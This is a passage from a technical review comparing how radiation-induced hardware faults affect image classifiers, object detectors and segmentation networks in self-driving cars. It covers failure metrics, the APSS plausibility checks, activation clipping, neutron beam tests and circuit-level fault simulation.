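| Drop in mIoU | Critical (about 12.6 points) | Accepted (about 1.3 points) |

The pedestrian is in the same danger in both columns, but two of the rules treat losing that pedestrian as minor if other people are still visible elsewhere in the picture. The rule about classes can also be too strict, because a single stray pixel labelled "train" adds a class, and the rule then counts an otherwise harmless fault as critical.

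### How mIoU hides harm

The missing pedestrian affects the mIoU of a whole test set even less. If the set has 40,000 "person" pixels and the network had found all of them without false positives, losing the pedestrian's 4,000 pixels lowers the IoU of that class from 1 to 0.90. Cityscapes scores 19 classes, so the mIoU falls by 0.10/19, or about half a percentage point. With 4 million "person" pixels, it would fall by about 0.005 percentage points.

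Iurada and colleagues report both the mIoU and the share of critical faults, and the two can diverge. On synthetic street scenes from the game GTA5, one version of the network was protected by a modified activation function. Faults lowered its mIoU by only 0.58 points, but 5.26 percent of them were critical. On Cityscapes, another protected version had an mIoU under faults 3.5 points higher than the unprotected network's, but almost the same share of critical faults. In the worst Cityscapes case, two of the protected versions lost the "person" class entirely.

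A large change in the output can also have little effect on mIoU because newly correct pixels can offset newly wrong ones. *Fault Detection Metrics in Image Segmentation Neural Networks* (Fezza, 2025) gives an example in which a fault changed about 7 percent of the pixels. A human judged the result critical, but the drop in mIoU was too small for the rule to classify it that way.

The mIoU can also make a fault look worse than it is. In another of Fezza's examples, only about 1 percent of the pixels changed and a human judged the map harmless, but the IoU between the faulty and fault-free maps, averaged over classes, was 0.62. The average was probably this low because a class with very few pixels counts as much as the road does.

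### Checking a map without a fault-free copy

These rules all need either the fault-free output or the ground truth, and a car on the road has neither. Faults can also corrupt a second neural network used to check the first. Turco and colleagues instead developed APSS, four simple measures (area, position, symmetry and shape) that can reveal an implausible map from the map alone.

- Area is the number of pixels in each class.
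- Position gives every pixel a weight that rises steadily across the image from 1 to the total number of pixels, and adds up the weights of the pixels in each class.
- Symmetry folds the map along its middle, keeps the places where a class appears in both halves, and adds up their weights. The method does this once from side to side and once from top to bottom.
- Shape counts the right-angled corners on the borders between classes, where a horizontal and a vertical run of at least three border pixels meet.

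For the 19 Cityscapes classes, this gives 77 numbers per map, four per class plus one count of corners. Computing them requires only integer arithmetic.

Very different maps can have the same value on one measure. For example, in an image of two rows and three columns, the position weights are 1, 2 and 3 in the top row and 4, 5 and 6 in the bottom row. A class that fills the top row scores 6, and so does a class that occupies only the bottom right pixel. The method uses several measures partly because a map that looks normal on one may look abnormal on another.

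To calibrate the method, the researchers ran the fault-free Fast-SCNN network on the 2,975 training images of Cityscapes and recorded the lowest and highest value of each measure as its normal range. Road, for instance, covered between 0.06 and 58.3 percent of the image, and the number of corners ranged from 13 to 1,220. In use, the method raises an alarm if any of the 77 values is outside its range. A map labelled entirely as road triggers the alarm because both its road area and its number of corners are out of range.

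In one test, researchers injected 8,439 faults into the weights of Fast-SCNN, always in the top exponent bit, and ran the network on 500 images not used for calibration. From the more than 4 million resulting maps, they randomly sampled 68,001 image-fault pairs and labelled each by hand as critical or not.

| Method | Critical maps detected | False alarms on non-critical maps |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 96.37% | 0.26% |
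| Position | 95.76% | 0.21% |
| Symmetry | 97.74% | 1.17% |
| Shape | 56.76% | 0.20% |
| All four (APSS) | 99.05% | 1.83% |
| Changed pixels, needs fault-free output | 99.97% | 11.08% |
| Drop in mIoU, needs ground truth | 99.40% | 0.19% |

APSS performs almost as well as the two methods that compare against a correct map. But the test was fairly easy, because flips of the top exponent bit tend to ruin the output. The labellers judged 88 percent of the maps critical, and 43 percent of all the maps contained only one class, almost always road. A simple check for single-class maps would find those. APSS caught about 98.1 percent of the remaining critical maps.

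In four of Fezza's five examples of misses, more than 70 percent of the pixels had changed, but the wrong regions happened to have areas, positions and outlines within the normal ranges. In the fifth, only about 1 percent of the pixels had changed. Such subtle failures are rare in this dataset. Fault-free maps would be a better guide to everyday false alarms, and APSS raised an alarm on 1.11 percent of the fault-free Cityscapes test images. At 30 frames per second, that averages one false alarm every three seconds, in a car whose memory might suffer a bit flip only once in several months.

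### How the labellers defined "critical"

The 99.05 percent depends on what the labellers considered critical. Turco and colleagues gave them three rules, and meeting any one was enough:

- Every pixel has the same class.
- A large, continuous area is wrong and distorts the apparent shape of an object.
- A connected region is wrong and involves a class associated with people, which includes pedestrians, riders, bicycles and all motor vehicles.

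These rules reflect real danger better than a percentage of pixels does, because a missing pedestrian counts regardless of size. They still leave much to judgement, since they set no minimum for a "large" area and don't consider whether an object is in the car's path. A few wrong pixels on a parked car 100 metres away could count as critical. Turco's *Enhancing AI Systems Safety and Reliability* describes the labels as having almost no annotation error, but this is hard to assess without a figure for how often independent labellers agreed.

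APSS is also poorly suited to the rule about people. In the calibration images, the smallest area of every class except road was zero, because any other class can be absent from a normal street. A fault that erases all the pedestrians therefore cannot trigger the lower limit for "person". APSS would detect such a fault only if the class that replaced them became too large, moved to an unusual place or disturbed the corner count. It would probably miss a single distant pedestrian relabelled as road.

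Fezza compared the methods under different assumptions about how serious a missed critical map is relative to a false alarm. When a miss was assumed to be far worse, counting changed pixels was the safest choice despite its many false alarms, and APSS was the riskiest of the leading methods.

### Whether the limits work elsewhere

Simple probability gives a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. If a new image resembles the 2,975 calibration images, it has a 1 in 2,976 chance of setting a new maximum on a given measure, and at most a 2.6 percent chance of doing so on at least one of the 77 measures. The measured false alarm rates were lower, at 1.11 percent on the test images and 1.60 percent on the validation images, which fits this estimate because measures such as area and position tend to rise together.

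The estimate fails when the scenes change. Sky never covered more than 25.15 percent of a calibration image, so every frame from an open country road might raise an alarm. Fezza found large differences even within Cityscapes. Buses covered at most 26.91 percent of a training image but 47.70 percent of a test image, while the maximum for walls fell from 42.87 percent in the training images to 14.03 percent in the test images. Setting the area limits from the test images instead of the training images produced almost ten times as many false alarms on the labelled maps, but cut the misses by about 40 percent.

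Wider limits would reduce these false alarms but leave more faults undetected. Each limit is the most extreme value seen during calibration, so adding calibration images can widen it but never narrow it. Fezza suggests adjusting the limits to the position of the horizon, which might help when the camera angle or terrain changes.

The limits also depend on the network. Fast-SCNN reached an mIoU of 54.84 percent on the validation images without any fault, so its "normal" ranges include its ordinary mistakes. A more accurate network might have tighter ranges that make faults easier to spot, but it would have to be recalibrated and tested to confirm this. The training framework can matter too. Turco reports that errors spread differently through identical architectures trained in PyTorch and TensorFlow. DeepLabV3 was the only segmentation design among the 16 benchmark networks behind that finding,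 and it received 1,852 faults, compared with 16,600 for each classifier.

### Using earlier frames

APSS checks each frame separately. Fezza chose this because a critical fault may already have corrupted the previous frames. If a weight flips and stays wrong, the map may change suddenly at that moment, but each later map will resemble the one before it. A check that looks only for sudden changes can therefore catch the fault only when the weight flips.

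A better check would also use the camera images. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues mention a method for object detectors that compares the change between two input frames with the change between the two outputs, which should be related if the network is working correctly. In segmentation, this method should expose a map stuck on "road" while the view keeps changing. It would help less with one missing pedestrian, because the rest of the map would still change as expected. A momentary neuron fault is easier to catch, since the pedestrian would vanish for one frame and return in the next. But real pedestrians also disappear suddenly when they step behind a van, so the check would need to detect when something is blocking the view.

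## Studies that compare tasks directly

Most of the results so far come from separate experiments, in which the network, the images and the definition of failure changed along with the task. A few studies, all involving researchers at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, apply one fault injection method to two or three tasks, but none has yet changed only the task.

### A digit classifier and a small detector

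The earliest comparison, made in 2019 and described by Ruospo and colleagues in 2025, tested a version of LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, and tiny YOLO, a reduced version of YOLOv3. The researchers injected between 7,128 and 9,604 stuck-at faults into the weights of each layer, enough for a margin of error of 1 percentage point at 95 percent confidence.

In LeNet, unsafe faults were about 50 percent more common in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected layers, where a separate weight links each input to each neuron. In tiny YOLO, only the first convolutional layer differed clearly from the rest. The researchers suggest that feature extraction plays a different role in detection than in classification.

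A simpler explanation is that tiny YOLO has no fully connected layers. Ruospo and colleagues list two, with 884,736 and 65,280 weights, but both counts match convolutions. The first is 384 × 256 × 9, the size of a convolution that turns 384 feature maps into 256 using 3 × 3 patches. The second is 256 × 255, the size of a convolution that processes one cell at a time. YOLO needs 255 outputs at each position for three candidate boxes, each with four coordinates, one confidence score and 80 class scores. Ruospo and colleagues list an earlier layer of the same kind, with 512 × 255 weights, as convolutional.

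The type of layer matters because a convolution reuses its weights. LeNet's first layer applies each weight at up to 784 positions in a 28 × 28 image, so one bad weight can spoil a whole feature map. Each of the 3.2 million weights in its first fully connected layer is used only once per image. This difference could explain the gap in LeNet, and tiny YOLO would show no such gap whatever its task. A classifier made almost entirely of convolutional layers, such as ResNet-20, would be a better comparison for tiny YOLO.

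LeNet's failure rule is based on one label and its confidence, while tiny YOLO's is based on a list of boxes, so the two networks' failure rates are not comparable. Each rule is still valid for ranking the layers within its network.

The small number of images is a problem even for that ranking. To make time for so many faults, the researchers used 37 images for LeNet and only seven for tiny YOLO. At 0.2 seconds per image, testing every tiny YOLO fault on 100 images would have taken 26 days instead of just under two. One of the seven images was a crowded picture of horses, in which the faulty detector reported a single sheep. This picture had more unsafe faults than the others in every layer, with an increase of 10 percent in the first. If that means 10 percentage points above the other six pictures, it raised the first layer's average by 1.4 points, which is more than the stated margin of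 error.

In both networks, every unsafe fault came from an exponent bit, which is consistent with the larger studies of each task.

### One suite in two frameworks

In *Benchmark Suite for Resilience Assessment of Deep Learning Models*, Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues (2026) present a common set of networks for researchers to test: 15 trained classifiers and one segmentation network, DeepLabV3. They converted each network from PyTorch to TensorFlow, the two most common software frameworks, and kept the same weights. They then injected the same list of stuck-at faults into both versions, so any difference between them must come from how the software and the machine running it do the arithmetic.

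In classifiers, the choice of framework mostly affected small errors that did not change the label. *A Benchmark Suite to Evaluate DNN's Resilience*, a shorter account by Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues, gives figures for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. There, 41.65 percent of faults left every class score unchanged in PyTorch, compared with 46.65 percent in TensorFlow, but the rates of wrong labels differed by only about 0.01 percentage points. For MobileNetV2, PyTorch instead had over 15 percent more runs with unchanged scores than TensorFlow. The frameworks round numbers differently, so a tiny error can be rounded away in one but still change the last digits of a score in the other.

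When ResNet-18 classified German traffic signs, its rate of wrong labels differed by 0.28 points between frameworks. The rate hardly differed on the other two datasets.

Training also affected how often faults caused errors. Bolchini and colleagues compared five versions of ResNet-20, all about 91 percent accurate, under the same faults. The rate of wrong labels differed between two versions by 0.28 percentage points, or 465,556 of 166 million predictions. This is a large difference, given that other groups found that 0.1 to 1.6 percent of faults changed a classifier's output. Training alone could therefore explain a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point between a classifier and a segmentation network.

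For DeepLabV3, the researchers sorted the maps by Burel, Evans and Anghel's rule, with its limit of 1 percent of changed pixels.

| Result for DeepLabV3 | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| No pixel changes class | 79.90% | 88.69% |
| Tolerable change | 18.75% | 9.00% |
| Critical change | 1.35% | 2.31% |

TensorFlow had fewer changed maps than PyTorch but 70 percent more critical ones. Bolchini and colleagues suspect that the frameworks use different convolution algorithms, which they could not force to match. With only 1,852 faults, the PyTorch rate of 1.35 percent has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points at 99 percent confidence. Both versions received the same faults, so chance in choosing them cannot explain the gap seen here, but the gap could be larger or smaller for other faults.

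The PyTorch masking rates, 79.9 percent for segmentation and 41.65 percent for classification, are not directly comparable, because "masked" means that no score changed in the classifier but that no label changed in DeepLabV3. If a classifier's fault also counted as masked whenever the top label stayed the same, the classifier's rate would probably be above 98 percent, judging by the other groups' results. Segmentation would then look much more fragile, since 20 percent of its maps had at least one changed pixel. If only critical maps count as failures, DeepLabV3's failure rate is close to that of ordinary classifiers.

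The suite can't isolate the effect of the task. DeepLabV3 has a ResNet-50 backbone, which none of the classifiers shares. It also processes PASCAL VOC photographs, while most of the classifiers process 32 × 32 pixel images. The suite has no detectors, and all its networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers.

The kind of fault may matter more than any of this. When Iurada and colleagues corrupted stripes and blocks of DeepLabV3's feature maps, the share of critical faults on Cityscapes was 10 to 17 times the rates in the benchmark suite, although the backbone and the definition of a critical map were the same. Cityscapes' street scenes may explain part of the increase, but a comparison between tasks would mean little if the classifier received single-bit faults and the segmentation network received corrupted stripes.

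### Three tasks on one backbone

Work on split computing comes closest to a controlled comparison. In split computing, a small device runs the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest. To send less data, the device uses a narrow layer that compresses the features into a few channels and converts them to 8-bit integers.

In the master's thesis *Reliability evaluation of Split Computing Neural Networks*, Esposito (2023) tested a classifier, the detector Faster R-CNN and the segmentation network DeepLabV3, all with a ResNet-50 backbone. Esposito injected 54,016 weight faults into each network, in the layers that run on the device.

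| | Classifier | Faster R-CNN | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 500 or 5,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Main test for a critical result | The top label changes | A box changes class, or its IoU with the fault-free box is 0.6 or less | More than 10% of pixels change |
| Reported damage | Accuracy fell by less than 10% in almost every setting | Boxes lost 10 to 16% of their overlap with the fault-free boxes | Over 30% of maps were critical at four of the six compression levels |

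DeepLabV3 looks the most fragile, but the last row uses three different measures that can't be compared directly. A loss of accuracy is an average over all images, while a share of critical maps counts each map as either failed or not. All the rates are also higher than random flips across all 32 bits would produce, because Esposito injected faults only in the top 13. If flips in the other bits are harmless, random flips would do about 40 percent as much damage.

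The thesis also tested SSD, a one-stage detector with a different backbone. When the features were reduced to six channels, SSD's boxes lost 39 to 43 percent of their overlap, compared with 11 to 12 percent for Faster R-CNN. This loss can differ more than threefold between two networks for the same task, so testing one network per task is not enough to rank the tasks.

When a fault changed Faster R-CNN's output, the detector returned no boxes in more than half of cases. This is consistent with Qutub and colleagues, who found that faults mostly make this detector miss objects. But Esposito attributes such empty results to invalid numbers, which Qutub and colleagues count separately as detectable errors.

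A thesis is weaker evidence than the larger published studies, and this one has inconsistencies. It gives two different numbers of test images for the classifier. It also reports that faults in the first layer of another classifier, MobileNet, removed 96 percent of its accuracy on average, although flips in the lowest of the tested bits removed less than 1 percent. The thesis is useful for its design, but its failure rates need confirmation.

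Munir controlled the faults better because YOLOP produces all its outputs from one backbone in a single run. Each fault in the backbone reaches the object detector and both segmentation outputs (lane lines and drivable road). Munir called an output unusable if it failed any of several thresholds. For example, a segmentation map needed an IoU of at least 0.90 with the fault-free map, and the detector had to match at least 90 percent of the original boxes with an IoU of 0.5 or more.

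Averaged over five patterns of damage and five driving scenes, lane-line segmentation failed the IoU test in 6.7 percent of runs and drivable-road segmentation failed it in 1.7 percent. The detector failed its matching test in 1.4 percent. Munir concludes that lane lines are the most vulnerable output and object detection the least. But the failure rates of the two segmentation outputs differ by a factor of four, while those of the road and the detector are close, so the results don't show that segmentation in general is more fragile than detection.

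Lane lines are thin, which could explain much of the difference. If a fault shifts an 8-pixel-wide lane marking sideways by one pixel, the old and new markings overlap by 7 pixels and together cover 9, so their IoU is 0.78 and the output fails. The same shift in a road 600 pixels wide gives an IoU of 0.997. A box moved by one pixel would easily pass the detector's threshold of 0.5. A test based on how far each boundary moved, in pixels or in metres on the road, would treat the three outputs more equally.

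Bit flips could produce a different order from Munir's random noise, because extreme values can flood the detector with false boxes.

### Protection by range restriction

Researchers have also tested whether range restriction, a protection developed for classifiers, works in the other tasks. It targets the most harmful bit flips, which create abnormally large activations. An engineer runs the fault-free network on training images and records the largest activation in each layer. In use, the network replaces any activation above that limit with either the limit or zero. If a layer's limit is 12 and a fault produces 10^30, the next layer receives 12 or 0, but a faulty value of 11 passes unchanged.

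Early versions for classifiers include Ranger, which adds checks based on recorded ranges, and ReLU6, an activation function that caps every value at 6. ReLU6 is simple because every layer uses the same limit, but a network must usually be trained with that limit to stay accurate.

In *Enhancing the Reliability of Split Computing Deep Neural Networks*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues tested clipping with retraining on a MobileNet classifier and the SSD detector. They set each limit to the largest activation in the fault-free network, then retrained the network with the limits in place. The classifier had 17.73 percent fewer critical corruptions in one version and 14.31 percent fewer in another. In the detector, the share of boxes with a wrong label fell from 16.1 to 8.8 percent, and the share with a wrong position or shape from 32.0 to 22.1 percent. Clipping added less than 0.2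 percent to the computation in either network.

The same researchers tried to protect the step that converts features to 8-bit integers, which maps the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 255. If the features normally run from 0 to 10 and a fault creates a value of one million, every normal value rounds to 0. Cutting off the lowest and highest 5 percent of values before the conversion prevents this. It improved the classifier's fault coverage by 1 to 3.2 percent, and the detector also gained less from it than from clipping.

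These results suggest that clipping can help both tasks, but they don't show that a method tuned for classifiers works unchanged in a detector. Esposito and colleagues tested Ranger and a ReLU6 method only on the classifier. They also left out detectors such as YOLOv4, which use features from several depths and are hard to split. The smaller gains are uncertain because the margin of error is 5 percentage points.

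In his earlier thesis, Esposito found that similar clipping with retraining made SSD slightly worse, increasing the loss of box overlap under faults by 0.6 to 2 points, depending on the layer. The clipped detector was already less accurate without faults, with an average IoU of 41.11 percent instead of 45.14 percent. A poorly retrained detector may have more boxes close to the confidence threshold, where a small error can remove them. Clipping helped the MobileNet classifier by about 6 points on average, mostly in the last of the five layers tested.

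Other evidence for detectors is more favourable. Syed and colleagues' Global Clipper worked well in two transformer detectors, although one needed a modified version.

The clearest example of a classifier method that only partly transfers to another task comes from segmentation. Iurada and colleagues reused a fault injector from work on classifiers to compare five kinds of protection in DeepLabV3. These included fault-aware training, which exposes the network to artificial faults while it learns. AMMS records the average, minimum, maximum and spread of each layer's activations after training and sets suspicious values to zero. ReLUMax, their own method, stores the largest value seen in each feature map during training and sets anything above it to zero.

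| Protection | Critical faults, GTA5 | Critical faults, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.20% | 23.06% |
| Fault-aware training | 14.43% | 22.97% |
| ReLU6 | 12.16% | 23.10% |
| ReLU6 and fault-aware training | 10.90% | 21.85% |
| AMMS | 7.61% | 17.33% |
| ReLUMax | 5.26% | 13.00% |

ReLU6 prevented over a third of the critical faults on the synthetic GTA5 scenes but none on the real street scenes in Cityscapes, even with the same network and fault injector. ReLUMax prevented 73 percent on GTA5 and 44 percent on Cityscapes.

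ReLU6's fixed limit of 6 may be too loose for many feature maps. Suppose the values in a 7 × 7 map are normally about 0.5 and a fault fills one column with huge numbers, which the limit reduces to 6. A classifier that averages the map gets 1.3 instead of 0.5, a modest error that may not change the label. A segmentation network doesn't average the map, so seven cells pass to the next layers at 12 times their normal value and can distort a strip of the image. In the worst Cityscapes example, the ReLU6 network labelled scattered blobs of the street as people. A separate limit for each map would catch most of these values.

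With ReLUMax, the network was uncertain about 63 percent of the small patches it got wrong under faults on Cityscapes, compared with 57 percent without protection. Checking the network's confidence would therefore still miss more than a third of these errors.

Range restriction appears useful in all three tasks, at least for floating-point networks, but engineers need to set the limits for each network and test the result on realistic images. An improvement in a classifier doesn't guarantee one in a detector or segmentation network with the same backbone.

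### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would train one backbone, freeze its weights and attach a separate output for each task. Without freezing, further training would change the weights, so the same bit flip could have different effects across tasks. For example, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.9 into a huge number but 1.1 into NaN. A second experiment could let each task retrain the backbone and measure how much that changes the results.

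A direct comparison should run the same images through all three networks in the same framework, with the same bit flipped in the same weight or activation. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* describes software for this, PyTorchALFI, which logs the location of every fault so that researchers can repeat it in a healthy, faulty or protected network. If each task had separate random faults, distinguishing a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 1.5 percent would take about 7,700 faults per task, at 95 percent confidence and with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Using the same faults for every task should reduce that number, because many faults will have the same result in all three networks.

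Faults in the output layers need a separate count, since these layers differ in size and have no exact equivalents in the other tasks. If *r* is the number of flips per bit per hour, the failure rate of the whole network is

*r* × (*B*_backbone × *p*_backbone + *B*_output × *p*_output),

where *B* is the number of bits in each part and *p* is the share of flips there that cause a failure. Suppose the backbone has 750 million bits, the classifier's output layer 65 million and the segmentation network's output layers 500 million. If 1 percent of flips cause a failure everywhere, the segmentation network fails 1.5 times as often as the classifier, although each flip is equally dangerous in both. Researchers should report both the risk per flip and the risk per hour.

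The hardest part of comparing tasks directly is defining failures that mean the same thing in each. A wrong weather label is not equivalent to a missed pedestrian, so the classifier would have to answer a question that affects how the car should drive, such as whether a person is in the lane ahead.

| Consequence | Classifier | Detector | Segmentation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car misses a pedestrian in its lane | "Person ahead" changes to "clear" | No "person" box matches the pedestrian | Less than half of the pedestrian's pixels are labelled "person" |
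| The car reacts to an empty lane | "Clear" changes to "person ahead" | A false "person" box appears in the lane | A person-sized patch of false "person" pixels appears in the lane |

The thresholds in the table are a matter of judgement, so researchers should repeat the comparison with stricter and looser ones. If the ranking of the tasks changes, the difference between them comes from the choice of thresholds. Researchers should also test several networks for each task, given how much SSD and Faster R-CNN differed.

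Researchers could use the same experiment to test protection by putting one set of activation limits in the shared backbone and measuring how many failures it prevents in each task. They would then need to repeat the tests on real hardware, because the ranking of networks can change depending on the level at which faults enter the system.

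## Radiation tests and hardware-level simulation

Software fault injection usually corrupts a weight or a neuron value, but a neutron can strike any part of a chip, including circuits that hold neither. To find out how much this matters, researchers put chips in radiation beams or simulate their circuits in detail.

### How a beam test works

In a beam test, a chip processes images while neutrons pass through it, and researchers compare each output with the fault-free one. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested a classifier and several detectors this way on graphics processors (GPUs), at ChipIR in the UK and LANSCE in the United States. Both beams have a range of neutron energies similar to that in the atmosphere. A watchdog program restarted any program that hung, and a remote switch turned the host computer off and on again if it stopped responding.

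The beam supplied about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with 13 per hour at sea level. One hour in the beam equals about 110,000 years of natural exposure. Even so, fewer than one run in 1,000 had an error, so two particles rarely corrupted the same run.

The total number of neutrons per square centimetre is called the fluence. Dividing the number of errors by the fluence gives the cross-section, an area that expresses how easily neutrons cause errors in the chip. Multiplying this by the natural flux gives the failure rate:

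failures per billion hours = (errors / fluence) × 13 × 10^9.

For example, 50 errors at a fluence of 10^11 neutrons per square centimetre give a cross-section of 5 × 10^−10 square centimetres and a rate of 6.5 failures per billion hours. Random variation alone makes a count of 50 uncertain by about ±14, so the true rate could be from about 4.7 to 8.3 failures per billion hours.

A beam test exposes the schedulers, control circuits and arithmetic units that software injection can't reach, and each part fails as often as it would in nature. It also gives a failure rate per hour, whereas an injection experiment gives only the chance that a fault does damage once it has occurred. However, researchers in a beam test can see the wrong output but not where the particle struck.

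In every configuration that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested, crashes and hangs were more common than silent corruption. They suspect the cause is faults that occur while the GPU and the main processor synchronise. Flipping a bit in a stored weight doesn't reproduce this kind of failure.

### One particle, many wrong values

A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, and each thread works on different output values. If a neutron upsets the circuit that schedules a warp, all 32 threads can produce wrong results. *Can we Rely on Self-Driving Cars?* (Rech, 2022) reports that only 43 percent of corrupted convolutions on GPUs had a single wrong value. Another 12 percent had several wrong values in one row or column, and 45 percent had a rectangular block of wrong values. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues flipped single bits in a matrix multiplication, the calculation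 behind most network layers, they always got only one wrong value.

They therefore injected larger errors into the detector YOLOv3, using patterns from earlier circuit simulations of a GPU. One pattern replaced a single result with a random number. Two others replaced a result in all 32 threads of a warp, one with random numbers and the other with zeros. They injected 2,000 faults of each kind, including ordinary bit flips, and counted a silent corruption as critical if it changed the detections.

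| Source of errors in YOLOv3 | Critical, 16-bit | Critical, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Single bit flip | about 7% | about 3% |
| Random value in one thread | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Random values in a whole warp | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| All four patterns combined | about 24% | about 27% |
| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |

The combined patterns came close to the beam result in both number formats. Their critical rate was 3.53 times that of single bit flips in the 16-bit network and 8.66 times in the 32-bit one.

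The agreement is encouraging, but it depends partly on how the researchers set up the comparison. They injected equal numbers of the four patterns, although neutrons may not cause them equally often, and a different mix would change the total. They also used only frames in which the beam had caused a critical error, and these frames are probably more prone to critical errors than average. The beam percentage is a share of silent corruptions, while injection studies normally report a share of all injected faults.

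The researchers injected these patterns only into YOLOv3 and standalone matrix multiplication, so there is no corresponding figure for a classifier, and whether the correction depends on the task is unknown. Averaging in a classifier might reduce the effect of a block of moderate errors, but it helps little against random 32-bit numbers, which are often enormous.

Estimates for segmentation probably need a large correction too. In DeepLabV3, stripes and blocks of errors copied from radiation tests were critical far more often than single stuck bits, although the test images also differed.

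### Which corruptions change a detection

Only some silent errors change what a self-driving car would do. *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor to evaluate object detection reliability in GPUs* (Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech, 2018) classifies these errors by comparing the detector's bounding boxes with and without a fault. An error had a major impact if the detector lost even one pedestrian, or if fewer than 90 percent of its boxes matched the originals. It had a minor impact if every pedestrian remained and up to 10 percent of the boxes were false. The criteria are stricter about missed pedestrians because a falsely detected pedestrian usually causes only an unnecessary stop.

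They then injected at least 10,000 faults into an early version of YOLO with 24 convolutional layers. Faults in a layer just before max-pooling were less likely to change the output, because pooling discards three-quarters of the values. Faults at the input of the last two fully connected layers caused no silent corruption, so protecting only those layers would have helped very little. Li and colleagues concluded that in classifiers, by contrast, faults in later layers are more likely to change the label.

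In the same experiments, YOLO's crash rate depended heavily on where the faults were injected. Faults in registers, the small stores that hold a processor's working values, crashed it about 74 percent of the time, mostly because the registers contained memory addresses. Faults in the results of instructions crashed it only about 12 percent of the time.

The team also tested HOG, an older pedestrian detector that isn't a neural network. Random values in the variables of its image-resizing step caused a major error in 20 percent of cases, but faults in the registers and instructions of the same step never changed a detection. The two tests would therefore lead an engineer to opposite decisions about whether to protect that step.

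Large errors are also fairly easy to catch in detectors. Rech describes a check that discards a frame if a value in max-pooling is more than ten times the normal maximum, and reports that it caught over 90 percent of critical errors. The check works on a similar principle to the range limits developed for classifiers.

### Moving the fault closer to the hardware

The way researchers inject faults can also change which protection looks best. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues tested the classifiers LeNet-5, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18 in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024). They corrupted weights and neuron values in software, and separately held bits at fixed values in the registers and arithmetic units that one GPU thread used.

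Faults in registers crashed the program in up to 47.5 percent of runs, with the highest rate in MobileNetV2, while faults in the weights never crashed it. The hardware-like faults also caused critical label changes more often, in up to 31 percent of runs compared with at most 10 percent for weight faults.

To compare the two levels fairly, the researchers measured how many bits each stuck fault changed, then flipped a similar share of bits in software. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy with up to one wrong bit per 100,000. All three protections limit the size of activations.

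| Protection | Fault-free accuracy | Flipped weight bits | Stuck bit in an arithmetic unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.14% | 30.66% | 67.27% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 84.13% | 41.26% | 50.35% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 72.80% | 30.64% | 71.70% |
| Ranger | 88.14% | 43.92% | 42.53% |

Ranger was the best protection against flipped weights and the worst against a stuck arithmetic unit, where the network did far better with no protection. Swap ReLU6 showed the opposite pattern, but it lowered the network's accuracy by 15 points even without a fault.

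The results for MobileNetV2 are less clear. Esposito and colleagues name Swap ReLU6 as the best protection against weight faults in one place and Adaptive Clipper in another. They also give two fault-free accuracies for the Swap ReLU6 version, 82.46 and 72.80 percent, so faults may not have caused all of its apparent loss under hardware-like faults. The reversal in ResNet-18 doesn't have this problem.

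All three networks are classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ranking would also change in a detector. But since the ranking changed even for classifiers, the result weakens the case for using software tests on a classifier to choose a detector's protection.

### Simulating the circuit

Many AI accelerators use a systolic array, a grid of small units that multiply, add and pass numbers to their neighbours. A faulty unit can corrupt the results of other units that receive its numbers. To capture how errors spread this way, *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) simulates an array of 8 × 8 units register by register.

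Simulating a whole chip this way is very slow, and the first layer of ResNet-50 alone took an hour and 16 minutes. ENFOR-SA cut this to about six seconds by simulating only the array. In the injection experiments, it simulates only the small block of calculations that contains the fault and runs the rest as ordinary software. These experiments were on average only 6 percent slower than pure software injection.

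The researchers injected nearly 42 million faults into ten classifiers with 8-bit values and counted a fault as critical if it changed the top label. The table shows four of the ten classifiers.

| Classifier | Critical, software only | Critical, simulated array |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.97% | 0.34% |
| DeiT-T (transformer) | 9.95% | 0.91% |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.02% | 0.85% |

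Software injection overestimated the vulnerability of all ten networks compared with the simulated array, by a factor of 1.6 to 5.5 for the convolutional networks and about 11 for the two transformers. It made the transformers look seven times as vulnerable as the average convolutional network, but the gap was less than twofold in the simulated array, where MobileNetV2 was the most vulnerable network. The injection method can therefore account for most of a large difference between two types of network.

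The array masks many faults before they reach the software. A wrong weight has no effect if the unit multiplies it by zero, and a weight that is corrupted near the end of a row passes through only a few more units. Other faults spread further than a software test would suggest. Each unit has a control signal that makes it take the running total from the unit above. If this signal flips during a calculation, the error can pass down the rest of the column.

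The corrections for ENFOR-SA and YOLOv3 go in opposite directions, but they measure different things. The GPU experiment measured how much worse an error is when it covers many values, and it included random numbers in floating-point formats. ENFOR-SA also counted the faults that disappear inside the hardware, and its 8-bit numbers can't become enormous as floating-point numbers can. No single factor converts software results into realistic ones, even for one task.

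Detailed simulations can also give different results. Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, used four methods to estimate how often a fault corrupts the output of a small 32-bit matrix unit. Their estimates were 5.3, 32.7, 64.4 and 87 percent. The models described the unit at different levels of detail and contained different numbers of storage elements. A hardware-level failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which parts of the chip the model includes.

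ENFOR-SA leaves out the memories and most of the control circuits around the array, so it can't estimate how often a whole chip would fail. But it works with pretrained PyTorch networks and should be fast enough for similar tests on detectors and segmentation networks.

### Vision transformers and the choice of images

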